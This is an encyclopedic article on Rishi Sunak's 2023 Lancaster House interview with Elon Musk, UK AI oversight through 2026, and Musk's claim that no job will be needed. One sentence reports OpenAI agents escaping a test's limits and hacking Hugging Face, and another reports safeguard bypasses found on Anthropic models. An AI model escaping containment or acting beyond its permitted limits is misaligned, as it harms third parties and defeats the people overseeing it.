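# Rishi Sunak's 2023 interview with Elon Musk at Lancaster House and the arguments it caused

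## How the conversation came about and how it was staged

On the evening of 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, interviewed the entrepreneur Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. They talked mostly about artificial intelligence, in front of an invited audience. Earlier that day Sunak had closed the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of AI held at Bletchley Park. Most of the attention afterwards went to Musk's remarks that AI needs a "referee" and that there will come a point where "no job is needed", and to the fact that a head of government had acted as the interviewer.

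Sunak, a Conservative, had been prime minister for just over a year. He had worked in finance before politics, held an MBA from Stanford in California, and had spent months pressing for Britain to take a leading part in regulating AI internationally. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owned X, formerly Twitter, which he had bought a year earlier for $44 billion. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) describes his long history with AI. He and Sam Altman were founding co-chairs of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and Musk contributed to its original $1 billion of funding. He left in 2018, citing conflicts of interest with his work at Tesla, and in July 2023 he announced his own AI company, xAI. When he came to London, he had been warning about AI for nearly a decade and was also competing to build it. xAI released its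 first model to testers the weekend after the interview (GZERO Media, *OK, Doomer*).

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Delegates discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the four kinds of risk they considered: misuse (chiefly by people outside governments), unforeseen capabilities, systems that escape human control, and the harm AI might do as it spreads through society. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on these risks. Sunak (2023) listed three further results in his closing speech the next afternoon, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. The computer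 scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on the state of the science, a group of governments and companies would voluntarily work together on testing new models before release, and South Korea and France would host further summits. A new government body, the AI Safety Institute, would carry out Britain's share of the testing.

### From the announcement to the stage

Sunak announced the interview on X on Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened. His post included a video in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into the X logo, an effect critics disliked even before the interview took place. The Next Web, in *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), called the interview a late addition to the schedule, and the details also seem to have been settled late. The summit was about to start or already under way when PoliticsHome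 published *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, yet it could report little about what the two men would discuss and did not know whether Musk would attend in person.

A photograph with Hogg (2025), in *Elon Musk has reportedly discussed strategies to oust Keir Starmer*, shows Musk talking to other delegates at Bletchley on Wednesday 1 November 2023. Sunak told the BBC that day that he wanted Musk there because he had invested in AI and developed it, and had talked for over a decade about the need for countries and companies to manage its risks together. Officials had "crowed for days" about getting the world's richest man to come, according to Stacey (2023), in *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*, and the interview grew out of their delight.

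Musk's remarks about the summit were mixed. At Bletchley he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity and doubted that people could control something far smarter than themselves, though he thought they might steer it. On Thursday, hours before the interview, he posted a cartoon on X with the word "Sigh". The Independent explained in *Elon Musk mocks politicians at AI summit ahead of interview* that the cartoon mocked politicians for voicing concern about AI while wanting to build it for themselves. That evening he thanked Sunak for holding the conference and predicted that it would "go down in history as being very important". Henshall writes that the cartoon could have made the evening tense, but that the mood was amiable. Sunak did not mention the cartoon in the recorded conversation.

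### Lancaster House

Sunak travelled back to London after his closing speech. He and Musk first spoke privately, and on stage each referred to things they had said in that conversation. Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company Century Tech, introduced them. The audience consisted of AI experts and business leaders, as City A.M. reported that evening in *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean*.

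Journalists could watch but not ask questions. A New Statesman writer who was there describes the press sitting in the back rows on one side of the long gallery. Guests from the technology industry could ask questions, and five did. According to a news summary on Audible, journalists asked the questions, but the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed* and a Sky News report carried by Newsio (2023) both contradict this. The questioners on the recording also introduce themselves as founders and company people.

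The arrangements for filming were tighter still. The BBC reported that television cameras could not enter and that Downing Street released its own footage. The New Statesman writer adds that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that other channels heard they could use the footage from X. Both accounts could be true if the government did the filming and X showed it first. A Crown copyright notice on a later transcript supports this. A pool photographer took stills, but anyone who wanted video depended on Sunak's office or Musk's company. The New Statesman writer thought the event ran "entirely on [Musk's] terms". That may be true of the broadcast rights, but the ban on cameras could just as easily have suited Downing Street, and the reports do not establish who asked for what.

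The conversation was recorded and shown later on X, although many people believe it went out live. The mistake began before the event, when newspapers reported what they expected. The Independent, in *Rishi Sunak heaps praise on Elon Musk ahead of cosy sit-down*, promised a "live-streamed interview". City A.M., writing between the event and the showing, reported that X would stream the full conversation at 9pm. The Press Association's report, which LBC ran as *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (2023), also describes it as appearing on X later.

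Another common mistake is to place the two men at Bletchley Park. Evans's sketch for the Spectator, *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in*, has them meeting there "last night". The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) shows how the confusion spreads. The article correctly places the conversation in Lancaster House, but its headline has Musk addressing the summit, and a photo caption places the summit in London.

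### Whether it was part of the summit

Matt Clifford, who organised the UK AI Safety Summit, said that the interview was not a summit event. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists him as the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. Much of the press, however, treated the interview as the summit's last session. Seal (2023), for Bloomberg, described it as "part of a two-day UK AI Safety Summit", and ITV News, in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time*, wrote that it was held "to close" the meeting.

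Clifford has the better case on the formal point. Sunak had already closed the summit at Bletchley with a speech that reviewed its results and mentioned neither Musk nor the interview. The evening event was at a different venue, and its audience was mostly business guests rather than the government delegations that had attended the summit. On stage, Sunak spoke of the summit as finished. Nothing Musk said at Lancaster House went into the Bletchley Declaration, which had been issued the day before, or bound any government or company.

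Still, the press had grounds for connecting the interview to the summit. Sunak announced it in the week of the summit, scheduled it for the evening the summit ended, and spent a good part of it telling Musk what the summit had achieved and asking for his opinion. The CSIS debrief calls the conversation "ostensibly a distinct event" but also a "representative conclusion" to the summit, since both put long-term risks first and caused controversy. "Ostensibly" seems about right, because the interview was a separate government event that the government was happy for people to see as the summit's finale.

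### The running order and the surviving record

The fullest text of the conversation is Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a machine transcript of a podcast episode. Someone uploaded the recording as that episode in April 2026 under the title "Latest: Elon Musk Predictions!!!", with an opening line that falsely presents it as a new interview. The transcript numbers the speakers without naming them and gets many words wrong ("magic gene" for "magic genie", "Demos" for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind), but it covers almost the whole conversation.

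Sunak began by repeating Bill Gates's praise of Musk and asked Musk why he had been warning about AI for so long. They discussed testing models before release, government's role as a referee, and whether officials could learn fast enough. They then turned to China's presence at the summit and to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. On jobs, Musk predicted a "universal high income", and Sunak worried about what would give people a sense of purpose. They finished with AI tutors, AI friends, and community notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to posts. The guests then asked questions. Alice Bentinck of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First asked what would make founding a company a more obvious career in Britain, and the head of a pharmacy chain asked what this all meant for ordinary people in Nottingham. A guest named as "Brent Herman" (probably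 the investor Brent Hoberman) asked about robots, and the founder of an AI company in Leeds asked about phishing. Someone from Adobe asked about cryptographic signatures that would show which pictures came from a real camera. Musk closed by putting the odds of a good outcome from AI at about 80 per cent.

Reports of the interview's length vary. Stacey gives 40 minutes, as does Mediaite's *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit*. ITV News and the Press Association give 50, and Sky gives "close to an hour". The podcast episode lasts 41 minutes, but it omits at least Lakhani's introduction and Sunak's welcome, which Mediaite quotes ("very proud, very excited to have you"). About 40 minutes of conversation plus these preliminaries would account for most of the difference.

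Readers are more likely to come across the version that the magazine Skeptic published on 28 June 2024. It ends after the exchange about AI friends, so it has no community notes, audience questions or closing odds, although its editors told readers that they had made "only minor edits for clarity". The missing answers to the audience include the passages on robots and start-ups, which British news outlets quoted within hours. The editors kept one answer, Sunak's description of putting AI into gov.uk, the government's website. He gave it in reply to the question about Nottingham, but they moved it into an earlier question of his own, so it reads as though he volunteered it.

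Some of the smaller changes affect the meaning. In the machine transcript, Musk says digital superintelligence "does pose a risk to the public". Skeptic turns this into a question, "does it pose a risk to the public?", at the point where he is explaining why government should have a role. It also has him say he was "somewhat concerned" for years, where he called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", as Henshall reported at the time. The editors cut Sunak's statement that "work gives you meaning", one of the few times he resisted anything Musk said. Video extracts on Dailymotion confirm that he said it, and include the remarks about a referee, the prediction about jobs and part of the discussion of community notes.

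The robot passage is also on video. In a clip that The Independent published as *Elon Musk warns of humanoid robots that can 'chase you anywhere'*, Musk says that you can escape a Tesla by running up a flight of stairs, but a humanoid robot could follow. A comparison of texts supports the start-up passage. Sky, the Press Association and the machine transcript all have Sunak asking how to "transpose that culture from places like Silicon Valley", where people are "unafraid to give up the security of a regular" pay cheque. The transcript shows that he was answering Bentinck's question about how British culture would have to change to produce more founders, which the news reports left out. The Press Association reported that he wanted to bring that culture "to the UK", but his words were "across the world".

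Reporters working quickly made other slips of this kind. The Press Association quoted Musk as calling AI the most disruptive force "in human history", but on the recording he says only "in history". City A.M. quoted him as saying that without China, AI safety was a "moot operation", when he had said "moot situation".

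## Musk's call for a referee and the powers the government had

On stage, Sunak told Musk that governments and companies had agreed that day on testing models before release, and asked what else governments should be doing. Musk began by saying that government should have a role where public safety is at risk. He said this does not apply to most software, because an app crashing on a phone is not a catastrophe. But he argued that digital superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does put the public at risk, so government should step in.

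Musk then addressed a fear he had heard in Silicon Valley from people who had never dealt with a regulator, that regulation would crush innovation, slow them down and annoy them. He agreed that it would be annoying. But he said he had dealt with regulators around the world through Tesla, SpaceX and Starlink, his satellite internet service, and agreed with nearly all of their rules. In the Dailymotion video, he puts his disagreements at "0.1% probably, or less than 1%"; Skeptic gives only the larger figure. He said experience had taught people that "having a referee is a good thing", adding that every sports game has one and nobody suggests playing without one.

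Sunak then asked whether governments could build up the expertise fast enough. Musk thought AI's capability was growing at least fivefold each year, perhaps tenfold, and that government was not used to moving at that speed. But he said it would be "very powerful" for government simply to have insight and tell the public about its concerns, even with "no firm regulations" and no "enforcement capability". Sunak replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that."

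### Rules, sight and penalties

A football referee watches the play up close, applies rules written beforehand, and can send players off. Musk wanted an official who could see what was happening and, more like a commentator, speak up about it. He did not oppose rules or penalties, but he thought this work was worth doing even without them.

The regulators Musk knew from his own companies have much more power than that. SpaceX cannot launch a rocket from the United States without a federal licence, and the American road safety agency can make Tesla recall cars. An AI referee with that kind of power could hold a model back until it passed. In *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*, Seal (2023) reported the referee line without the qualification and wrote that Musk had "renewed calls for regulations", which makes him sound firmer than he was that evening.

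A referee without legal powers has some merit, because officials who do not understand a technology will write bad rules for it, and a public warning can hurt a company that needs customers to trust it. But officials without legal powers see only what a company chooses to show them, and a company that expects a damaging verdict has a reason to show them less.

The New Statesman writer doubted that Musk meant even this much. The writer pointed out that Musk had spent years fighting and ignoring financial and data regulators, and that less than a month earlier he had posted that civilisation was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". The two statements are in tension but do not quite contradict each other, because a person can accept almost every rule individually and still think there are too many.

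### What Britain had in November 2023

The AI Safety Institute was the closest thing Britain had to a referee, but *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that it "is not a regulator". The institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The department argued that the institute was needed because nobody outside the AI companies could verify the tests they ran on their own models, and because only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security.

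Six days after the interview, Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford said nine developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He named X as one of them and Musk as its chief executive, but the official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Musk's AI company, xAI, which makes more sense.

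Clifford called the agreement a landmark, but told the MPs that it was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He said the companies had agreed to provide access, but the published text does not mention access to models. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place. The text sets no penalty for a company that refuses. The terms of access were in separate contracts, which officials were still negotiating with three leading labs.

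The institute also had not asked for full model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Clifford reasoned that testers need a model in the form the public will get, which means a chatbot if people will use it that way and the whole model if anyone will be able to download it. This is a sensible way to find out what an ordinary user could do with a model, though officials learn less about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

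Money was less of a problem. Mian said the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. When he was pressed on whether it was fully operational, he said it could already inform policy but that there was "definitely more for us to do in the build".

The King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws, had come the day before the hearing and contained no AI bill, although the committee had recommended a narrow one. In its March white paper, the government had said it expected to legislate to make existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, take account of a common set of principles on AI. Mian said there was no evidence yet that these regulators lacked the powers they needed. The committee's chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, replied that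 it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed changes to powers that Parliament had drawn up before AI advanced so quickly. He added that this was the last legislative programme before an election, so the next chance to legislate would not come until 2025.

On 13 December, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a different reason for not legislating yet. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually, but said that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, that new models were due within six months, and that a rushed law might stifle innovation. When Clark asked how a one-clause bill would stifle innovation, she answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone. Her point about timing is a good argument for having a voluntary agreement in the meantime, but not for delaying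 work on a bill, because starting later would also delay the law.

### The question about deepfakes

Clark used the Lancaster House conversation to test Mian's claim about existing regulators. He said the prime minister had raised deepfakes with Musk and that there were important elections the next year. He asked which regulator was responsible for stopping faked recordings from disrupting those elections.

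Mian named the Electoral Commission, and Clark asked whether it had the powers it needed. Mian said he would have to come back to the committee on the detail. When Clark pressed him, he said that he did not have the answer and that the department was considering the question as part of its response to the white paper. Clifford said he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission but assumed it could already act against a doctored photograph of a candidate. He argued that AI made such fakes easier to produce and more numerous, but not a new kind of problem. On that view, regulators needed more staff and skill but not new powers. Clark accepted that this might be right, but said the committee thought it "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

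The officials' general position was that existing regulators sufficed, and on the one example Clark chose, they had not checked.

His premise was slightly off, because in Skeptic's transcript Musk brings up deepfakes, as an example of that year's breakthroughs. By contrast, a caption in Byline Times' *We've Only Seen the Tip of the Iceberg* (2023) says that misinformation "didn't make the cut" for Sunak's questions. That is a little unfair, because Sunak did ask how X balanced free speech against moderation. He did not ask about elections, or about what X would do with a fake. That last question mattered in a case described by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in which X refused to remove a deepfake of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, saying it could not prove the recording was fake.

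### China, open models and robots

Musk's other remarks on safety raise the question of how much a referee in one country could observe. The objection to regulation he heard most often was that China would ignore it and take the lead. He therefore thought China's presence at the summit was "essential" and the effort "pointless" without it. According to the Reuters report that TechCentral carried, he wanted Britain, the United States and China aligned on safety because the leading work was happening there.

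China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not in the session on testing. By Musk's standard, the part of the summit most like refereeing therefore lacked a necessary participant. Clifford told the MPs that the organisers had always meant that session for like-minded countries. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". His reasoning works for chatbots that a company runs on its own computers, but much less well for open models, which people can download in other countries.

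Musk put open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. At the fivefold yearly growth he cited, a model six months behind would be a little under half as capable as the leading models, and one a year behind would be a fifth as capable. He thought that gap might be acceptable for now, but he expected open models to approach human intelligence eventually and did not know what to do about it. He still leaned slightly towards openness because people can at least look inside the models. But he also said they would find "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", which weakens that reason, since nobody can read the numbers to learn what a model will do. Testing is the only way to find out, and if a test goes badly after a developer has released the weights, nobody can take them back.

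Musk and Sunak came closest to a specific rule when they discussed robots. *Musk warns of humanoid robots that can chase you anywhere* (BreakingNews.ie, 2023) quotes Musk asking what would happen if humanoid robots "get a software update one day, and they're not so friendly any more". The two agreed that such machines might need a physical off switch, and Sunak said that delegates had discussed the idea at Bletchley that day. Musk's example shows the limits of testing before release, since an update can change a machine that has already passed.

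### The institute's powers by December 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and at first planned to go further than Sunak. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told large tech companies that an AI bill would focus on models like the one behind ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, but Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, linked its work to national security and protection from crime. The institute has since moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to its official page.

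Ministers kept giving much the same answer as Mian. Asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated this in April 2026 and said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform decisions. Three months later, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Regulation at the point of use does not cover an accident during a developer's own tests. In September the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Clifford, who had defended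 those commitments in 2023, was taking a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic while chairing a public research agency.

The voluntary system let the institute examine new models but gave it no power to act on the problems it found. ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States could examine frontier AI before release, and that he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary. In a Lords debate in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with a release anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the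 institute had tested both models beforehand.

Anthropic then declined to give the institute pre-release access to its next model, Koopman (2026) reported in September in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. Clifford had conceded this weakness in 2023, and the government had no law it could use to require access.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reacted quickly, asking in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether testing before release should be mandatory. They did not invite xAI. The committee's longer report in November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists what British law lacks, including powers to gain access to models, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "power to stop".

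The government has not ruled any of this out. Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that it declined to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence, but left room for narrower measures on national security. In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because its laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but Britain in 2026 had the opposite problem, because its inspectors had no law to enforce.

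On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails he wants countries to agree on:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
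- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to settle these in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a power to compel transparency or evaluation. The cyber security bill he promised to pass tightens the rules for essential services and extends them to data centres and IT providers, with fines for those that cut corners. His office's description of the bill mentions no requirement for developers to hand over models for testing.

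He has some reason to ask rather than order. Most of the leading developers are American, and Koopman reported that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that America would "encourage" AI and "not rein it in". Burnham called for global standards there hours later. A British law could still set conditions for releasing a model in Britain, which is all the peer had asked for in June.

### Musk's record since

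Musk has at times supported letting government do more than observe AI companies and issue warnings. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them. The governor vetoed it. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant the referee analogy seriously, because the bill had rules and penalties and would have applied to his own company, xAI. The company has been more selective. In July 2025 it signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that December it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

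In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Musk replied on X that Amodei was right, according to B.T.'s *AI-opråb om for høj hastighed får opbakning fra Musk og Altman* (2026). Altman agreed the same day and also promised to let in independent overseers with the kind of access that employees have, which Musk did not promise in his short post. Five days later King Charles met AI executives in Scotland to discuss common principles. Musk did not attend, according to *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs* (Koopman, 2026).

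Musk also proposed that month that AI companies check one another, which in his sporting analogy would make the players the referees. The German article *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026) reported that the other companies declined. The idea would address his worry at Lancaster House about slow governments, because rivals have the expertise and a strong incentive to look for faults. However, they also have secrets to protect and an interest in delaying each other's products.

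Musk's clearest clash with the British government was over a narrower harm, the intimate images of women and girls that Grok, xAI's chatbot, made without their consent. In this case, ministers could cite a ban. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and to have had the British position "upheld in practice". He did not name Musk there, but he had just mentioned banning the use of AI to make such images, so he probably meant this dispute.

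## The claim that no job will be needed

Sunak raised the subject of jobs, telling Musk that people asked him about it more than anything else to do with AI. They wanted to know whether they or their children would still have work. According to Skeptic's transcript, Sunak's answer was that AI was already creating jobs and that people were using it "more as a co-pilot versus replacing the person". He compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and said his job was to provide an "incredible education system", with retraining at any point in a career, so that people could keep up. He admitted that the effect on jobs was "still a concern" and asked Musk how people should feel about it.

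Musk told Sunak that AI would be the first thing smarter than the smartest human. He could not say exactly when, but he predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed". People could still work "for personal satisfaction", but "the AI will be able to do everything". He said he didn't know whether this made people comfortable or uncomfortable. He also predicted a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work), because AI would provide goods and services without any shortage. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, science fiction about a society in which machines provide for everyone, as a picture of that future.

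Sunak called universal high income "a nice phrase" and said that part of his job was to help people through the time before it arrived. But in the Dailymotion video he told Musk that he believed "work gives you meaning", and asked where people would get their drive and purpose if much of their work went away. Musk had raised the same problem. He joked that when he was working at three in the morning he sometimes wondered why he didn't wait for the AI to do it. Sunak suggested telling the AI to hurry up so that Musk could have a holiday.

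*Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* (Forrest, 2023) treated this as a dispute over the value of having a job. "Clashes" is too strong, because Sunak never said the prediction was wrong and only worried about what it would do to people. Musk's most serious answer was that people still race each other at the Olympics although machines are faster. Sunak liked the analogy and moved on to AI tutors. Freddy Gray pointed out in the *Spectator* that a better tutor does not explain why anyone would want to learn once machines know more than any human.

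### Sunak's statistic

To show how much work changes, Sunak cited an MIT study from "a couple of years ago", which he said had found that about 60 per cent of jobs at the time were ones nobody had done 40 years earlier. He almost certainly meant a 2022 working paper by the MIT economist David Autor and three co-authors. The published version, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), estimates that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. Sunak therefore had the right percentage but gave the period as 40 years instead of 78.

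The estimate is also rougher than it sounds. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify what people write on their forms. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find new titles. The bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers were in new work. Many of the new titles describe a speciality that had grown common enough to list. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, though people had long served wine in restaurants. The bureau also doesn't systematically delete titles that have died out, so the index can't show how much old work disappeared.

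Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that replace workers' tasks from inventions that make workers' output more useful. Jobs shrank in occupations exposed to the first kind and grew in those exposed to the second. Since about 1980, roughly the 40 years that Sunak mentioned, the harm to jobs from the first kind seems to have grown, while the benefit from the second has not, although the researchers warn that their measures are too imprecise to be conclusive. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, workers without a degree have found new work mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

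Even the correct statistic would not have refuted Musk's claim. New jobs appeared after 1940 because people could do things that machines could not. If AI can do everything, it can do the new jobs as well.

### Whether AI could do everything

The Irish Times headlined its report "AI will render all jobs obsolete", which combines three of Musk's claims. He said that AI would be able to do every task, that human work would therefore be unnecessary, and that everyone would be well off. Each of the first two claims could be true without the one after it.

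For AI to do every task, somebody would have to build a great many robots that can do things like fix a boiler in a cramped kitchen or lift a patient safely. Musk based his forecast on progress in models like those behind ChatGPT, saying that he had extrapolated "the points on a curve". That is a reasonable way to predict better models, but it is less useful for predicting how soon machines will manage physical work.

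Employers may also keep people on long after a machine can do the central task of their job. Paul Taylor gave an example in the London Review of Books early in 2024. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential AI researchers, had suggested that it was no longer worth training radiologists, because AI would interpret medical images within five years. By the time Taylor wrote, American regulators had approved 692 AI systems for medical use, 531 of them for radiology, yet one US job board still listed 470 vacancies for radiologists. Hinton conceded that he had been wrong. Taylor thought Hinton had judged the technology well but had not seen how hard it is to sell products in a regulated market, or how a profession changes when machines take over some of its tasks. The example shows that a job can last years longer than forecast, but it doesn't show that radiologists would keep their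 jobs if AI could do all of their work.

Musk's own Olympic example suggests that AI might never take over some work. Spectators pay to watch people run, even though machines can go faster. Some parents may likewise want a human teacher for their children, and some patients may want a human nurse.

### Why there could still be work, and why it might not pay

Even if AI can do every task better than people, there may still be a reason to hire a person. For example, an AI might produce 10 designs or teach 5 lessons in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or teach 2 lessons. Each lesson means 2 fewer designs if the AI teaches it, but only half a design fewer if the person does. If the person takes over two lessons, the AI saves 24 minutes, which is enough for 4 designs. So it makes sense for the person to teach and the AI to design. Economists call this comparative advantage. A less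 productive worker can still gain by doing the work that takes the least away from their other output.

The same numbers also limit the person's pay. A school that wants two lessons can hire the person for an hour or the AI for two fifths of an hour, so it will pay the person at most two fifths of the price of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs £50, the person can earn up to £20 an hour, but if it costs £1, the limit is 40p. There is still a job at 40p an hour, but nobody in Britain could live on it. A minimum wage would not help, because at any legal minimum above 40p the school would use the AI.

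Cheaper AI also lowers some of the prices the teacher pays. A design costs £5 when an AI hour costs £50, and 10p when an AI hour costs £1, so the teacher's maximum wage buys four designs either way. But some prices do not fall with the price of AI. Land is the obvious example, and energy may be another, since data centres compete for it. A teacher whose wage falls with the price of AI could therefore be unable to pay the rent.

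Musk's claim holds only if AI is extremely cheap and plentiful as well as capable. While computing power is scarce, its owners gain by using it for the work it does best and leaving other work to people.

Economists who have modelled full automation reach similar results. Pascual Restrepo found in 2025 that if computers can do all valuable work, people may still do some of it, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace them. Workers' share of national income falls towards zero as computing grows. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in 2024 that wages collapse if automation reaches the most complex tasks people can do. But if automation advances slowly enough, people always have harder work left to do, and wages can keep rising.

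Much of the disagreement is over whether people will run out of harder work to move to. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, does not expect recent AI to cause this. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites the agency's 2025 finding that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that most such jobs are more likely to change than to disappear. That study examined existing occupations and generative AI, so it is evidence about the near future, not about the machines Musk described.

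Taylor discusses Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who thinks the outcome depends partly on policy. Brynjolfsson calls the preference for replacing workers over making them more productive the "Turing Trap", and argues that governments encourage it by taxing labour more heavily than investment in machines. In describing AI as a "co-pilot", Sunak assumed that employers would choose to make workers more productive. Taylor thought Sunak had tried to steer Musk towards saying the same, and warned that the widespread belief that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys "isn't a given".

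The trade publication DatacenterDynamics called the word a "sanitized way of saying AI can do most of your job for you". Earlier on 2 November, Sunak had said AI could let a caseworker in the benefits department do a week's work in an hour. The publication asked why, if that were true, the department wouldn't cut its staff by a factor of thirty. The answer depends on how much more work there is to do. Cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more scans, but faster caseworkers do not lead people to claim more benefits. The department could give each claimant more help, but ministers would have to choose that over saving the money.

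### Who would receive the high income

Musk called AI "somewhat of a leveler or an equalizer" because everyone would have access to it. But access to a service doesn't give people a share of its profits. Almost anyone can use a search engine, for example, while the profits go to shareholders. If machines did all the work, the money that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the machines and the land and energy they used. Everyone else would need a share of that ownership or payments from a government that taxed the owners.

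Musk did not say which of these he had in mind, how high a high income would be, or who would pay it. The question of who would pay matters for Britain because most of the leading AI companies are American, so much of the income a British government needed to tax might be abroad. DatacenterDynamics suggested that Musk either saw no need to explain or did not want to face the idea that "billionaires might have to learn to share". It added that Banks's novels have the same gap, since they show the abundant society without explaining how it replaced capitalism.

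McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) noted in their Fortune article, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, that Musk had not explained how universal high income differs from universal basic income. In 2018 he had posted that a universal income would be necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs. Their main complaint was that workers stressed about the cost of living wanted help now. They cited a project in Denver that gave homeless people $1,000 a month. Within six months none of them was sleeping on the streets, and the share living in their own homes rose from 8 to 34 per cent. These results are an argument for giving cash to poor people today, whatever happens with AI, but the project didn't test whether a country could pay everyone a high income after most wages had gone.

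In January 2026, Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, told the Financial Times that Britain would need to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) together with lifelong learning for retraining, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. He had previously floated a tax on technology companies to fund a UBI, and worried that AI would enrich a small group who own the technology. Like Sunak, he favoured retraining, but he did not think it was enough. He gave no amount or date for a UBI.

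The hardest part of a basic income is funding it. *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that if AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear, tax receipts will fall just as the welfare bill rises. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would then run short when people needed it most.

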